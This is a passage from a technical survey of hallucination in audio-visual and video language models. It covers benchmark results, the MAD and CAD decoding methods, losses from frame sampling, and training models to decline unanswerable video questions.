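A model that ignores its input and says "yes" at a fixed rate gets two scores that add up to 100. For sounds, GroundingGPT's scores add up to 100.5 and Reka Core's to 105, so neither did much better than guessing. Gemini's add up to 116.5 for sounds and 172.5 for objects.

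Leng and colleagues attribute the poor results for sound to over-reliance on the picture. Blurring the video in the hammer clip did make a false "yes" less likely, but that is a single example. Their tests with sound alone suggest that the models are also poor at recognizing sounds. Given only a recording, Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly denied just 14.5% of absent sounds. Those questions were hard in a different way (one might be about barking when a dog only whimpers), but the picture can't have caused the errors because there wasn't one.

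A second benchmark from the same month, *AVHBench* (Kim, Oh and colleagues, 2024), allows a closer comparison because models answer the same questions with and without the other input. It contains 5,302 yes-or-no questions about 2,136 videos. Here are the accuracies, in per cent, of four of the six models tested. Guessing would score 50%.

| Model | Is it visible? Both inputs | Is it visible? Video only | Is it making a sound? Both inputs | Is it making a sound? Sound only |
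| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PandaGPT | 58.5 | 65.0 | 61.3 | 64.1 |
| Video-LLaMA | 50.1 | 50.0 | 50.2 | 58.4 |
| ChatBridge | 52.9 | 56.5 | 32.8 | 52.6 |
| OneLLM | 53.7 | 76.5 | 44.3 | 59.6 |

Removing the irrelevant input helped in 11 of the 12 comparisons across all six models, so the inputs do interfere with each other, but this interference explains only some of the errors. PandaGPT answered 38.7% of the sound questions wrong with the video and 35.9% without it. Among these four models, OneLLM improved most on the visual questions, and its developers had not trained it on sound and video together. Nearly half of the videos also had a soundtrack from another video, a mismatch that would be rare in ordinary use.

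Kim and colleagues then replaced both inputs with written captions, which raised accuracy further for most models. They suggest that language models have trouble handling several inputs at once. But better perception could also explain the gain, because the captions came from two specialised models, one for video and one for sound, that did better on these tasks than most of the models tested.

Training helped much more. Improving only the connection between the audio encoder and the language model raised Video-LLaMA's accuracy on the sound questions from 50.2% to 58.1%. Fine-tuning on 87,624 automatically generated questions, with both encoders frozen, raised it to 76.6%. The existing encoders must therefore have already provided much of the missing information, as Fu and colleagues found with images. However, the training and test questions came from nearly the same procedure. Even with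 both kinds of training, the model correctly judged whether a soundtrack belonged to its video only 55.6% of the time.

### Weighing the inputs for each question

Chung and colleagues' remedy for the splash, Modality-Adaptive Decoding (MAD), needs no retraining. It first asks the model whether the question requires sound, video or both, and converts the reply into three weights that add up to 1. It then combines predictions made with both inputs, with each one alone and with neither:

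score = (2 + 2γb) × both + (1 + γ(s − b)) × sound + (1 + γ(v − b)) × video − γ(s + v) × neither

Here s, v and b are the weights for sound, video and both, and γ is a constant, set to 2.5. Suppose the question is whether a splash can be heard, and the weights are 0.8 for sound, 0.1 for video and 0.1 for both. With invented predictions, where a positive number favours "yes", the calculation is:

| Input | Prediction | Multiplier | Result |
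| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both | 1.0 | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| Sound only | −1.5 | 2.75 | −4.13 |
| Video only | 1.5 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| Neither | 0.6 | −2.25 | −1.35 |

The total is about −1.5, so the answer changes from "yes" to "no". The method works this way only if the model answers correctly from the sound alone.

MAD raised Qwen2.5-Omni's accuracy from 72.7% to 81.4% and VideoLLaMA2-AV's from 73.5% to 81.3% on the three parts of Leng and colleagues' benchmark that test over-reliance on one input. On *AVHBench*, the gains were 4.7 and 2.0 points, respectively. For VideoLLaMA2-AV, giving all three weights the same value produced 5.9 points of the 7.8-point gain on the first benchmark, so most of that improvement came from combining the four predictions rather than from judging which input the question needed.

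*CAD* (Deng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) points out that MAD doesn't check whether the predictions agree. Its method compares the answers from sound alone, video alone and both together. If the sound-only and video-only answers disagree and the joint answer follows the less reliable one, the method gives the joint prediction less weight. It estimates reliability by multiplying an input's relevance by the lead of its top answer over the next most likely one. On the benchmark questions about misleading pictures and sounds, Qwen2.5-Omni scored 70.9% without either method, 80.6% with MAD and 85.0% with CAD.

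As with visual contrastive decoding, higher accuracy does not show that a model hallucinates less. The main results for both new methods combine questions about present and absent things, so accuracy could rise even if the model more often reports things that are absent.

Deng and colleagues also measured how often combining sound and video changes the answer. When Qwen2.5-Omni was right from sound alone and from video alone, it was wrong with both in 4.5% of cases. When it was wrong from each alone, it was right with both in 8.7% of cases. These figures exclude cases like the boat, in which the sound supports the right answer and the picture supports the wrong one.

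### What the model never receives from a video

Before a video reaches the encoder, software selects a limited number of frames. Deng and colleagues used two per second on most of their benchmarks, up to 768 frames. A typical video has about 30 frames per second, so this rate keeps one in 15. Sampling this way can lose brief events, fast movements and the order in which two things happened.

If the frames are evenly spaced and the event could come at any time, the chance that at least one frame shows it is:

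P(captured) = the smaller of 1 and (length of event / time between frames)

Suppose a fish leaps out of the water for half a second. At two frames per second, one frame should show the leap. If 768 frames are spread evenly over an hour-long video, they are about 4.7 seconds apart, and the chance that one shows the leap falls to 11%. Leng and colleagues gave GPT-4o only ten frames per video. In a two-minute clip, those frames would be 12 seconds apart, and the chance would be 4%.

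The answer to a question can therefore be in the user's video but missing from the model's input. For the model, such a question lies beyond the extrinsic boundary, and no probe can recover a frame that the software never passed on. The remedy is to sample more frames around the relevant moment.

Sampling also affects how a model should word an honest refusal. If a fish leaps between sampled frames, "none of the frames shows a fish" would be accurate, but "there is no fish in the video" would be a new false statement. The model may still receive the sound of the splash. If it infers a fish from that sound, it would be right about the video, even though no frame supports the claim.

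A direct test would keep the question and video fixed and change only whether the chosen frames include the leap. The experiments described here don't do this, so they can't show how many errors come from missing frames.

### Teaching video models to refuse

*Can Video LLMs Refuse to Answer?* (Yoon, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) studies questions that a model cannot answer even from the full video. In one example, a model correctly said that a video contained no cat, but named a breed when asked what breed the cat was.

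The UVQA dataset was built from written descriptions of videos, each altered by changing an object, a relationship or an attribute. GPT-4 wrote a question based on the altered description, along with a refusal that explained what was wrong. This produced 30,000 unanswerable training questions, which were combined with 30,000 answerable ones from an existing dataset. Three models were trained on the combined set with supervised fine-tuning and with DPO.

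The test had 300 questions of each kind. The table shows how many unanswerable questions the models declined after training, out of those they had tried to answer before it. It also shows how many answerable questions they declined after training, out of those they had answered correctly before it. The last column counts a refusal as correct only if it gives the right reason.

| Model and training | Unanswerable, now declined | Previously correct, now declined | Overall accuracy (before → after) |
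| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Video-LLaVA, fine-tuning | 66% | 50% | 24% → 47% |
| Video-LLaVA, DPO | 59% | 14% | 24% → 49% |
| VideoChat2, fine-tuning | 85% | 25% | 22% → 51% |
| VideoChat2, DPO | 71% | 9% | 22% → 54% |
| VLM-RLAIF, fine-tuning | 67% | 10% | 25% → 52% |
| VLM-RLAIF, DPO | 64% | 8% | 25% → 53% |

As with images, supervised fine-tuning produced more refusals than DPO, but also more false refusals. The models did worst on questions containing a wrong attribute, such as the wrong colour. After DPO, VLM-RLAIF correctly declined 42% of these questions, compared with 60% of questions about absent objects.

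The 50% figure for Video-LLaVA is hard to reconcile with the paper's other results. If the model had started declining half of the questions it used to get right, it would have needed to correct more than half of its earlier failures on answerable questions to reach the reported accuracy.

After DPO, VLM-RLAIF declined 43% of 100 human-written questions about videos from another source, compared with 64% in the main test. Some of the original refusals may have depended on the style of the questions, since GPT-4 wrote the unanswerable ones and the answerable ones came from elsewhere. Asking about the cat's breed with one video that has a cat and one that doesn't would remove that cue. Ahmed and colleagues did much the same with images.

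Instructions had much less effect than in Suresh and colleagues' experiments with images. Telling VLM-RLAIF to say when a video couldn't answer the question made it decline only 6% of the unanswerable questions it had previously tried to answer. Even a 72-billion-parameter LLaVA-Video model reached only 7%. Splitting each question into simpler ones, such as "Is there a cat in the video?", worked better than the untrained model but not as well as training, and it took about six times the resources to evaluate. The models could sometimes detect the false premise when asked about it directly, which matches He and Chen's results with images.

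For sound, the nearest equivalent to refusal training in these studies is fine-tuning on *AVHBench* questions. This teaches a model to say "no" when a sound is absent, which is a correct answer rather than a refusal. It doesn't show whether the model would decline to answer when a recording is too noisy to tell.

### Which image findings carry over

Familiar facts can also override what a video shows. Leng and colleagues collected clips that contradict common sense, such as fish flying through the air, and asked models whether the ordinary version was present. GPT-4o correctly answered "no" 84% of the time, but CogVLM2-Video only 5%. In the LLaVA-OneVision family, correct denials rose from 55.0% with a 0.5-billion-parameter language model to 75.5% with a 72-billion-parameter one. The larger models were also better at recognising what was present, which suggests that they discriminate better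 and don't just answer "no" more often.

Associations between things that often occur together extend to sound. Three open models reported absent objects and sounds more often when training captions had frequently mentioned them alongside something in the clip. This is a correlation, like the results from POPE.

Contrastive decoding was also unreliable. When Chung and colleagues extended the visual method to sound, accuracy on *AVHBench* fell by 7.0 points for VideoLLaMA2-AV and 3.2 points for Qwen2.5-Omni.

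These studies leave other findings from images untested. Deng and colleagues come close to testing for mirages in their video-only condition, where they ask about sounds without supplying a recording, but the model can answer only "yes" or "no" and so cannot say that the recording is missing. The refusal experiments also concern what a video contains, not what the model knows. A recording of the rare wader's call would test both. The model should name the bird if it knows the call, decline if it doesn't, and say that there is nothing to hear if the soundtrack is blank. Newer benchmarks such as *MISHAP-Bench* (2026), for models that take sound and text, and *OmniHalluc-L* (2026), for long answers based on several inputs, extend testing beyond the short yes-or-no questions behind most of these results.
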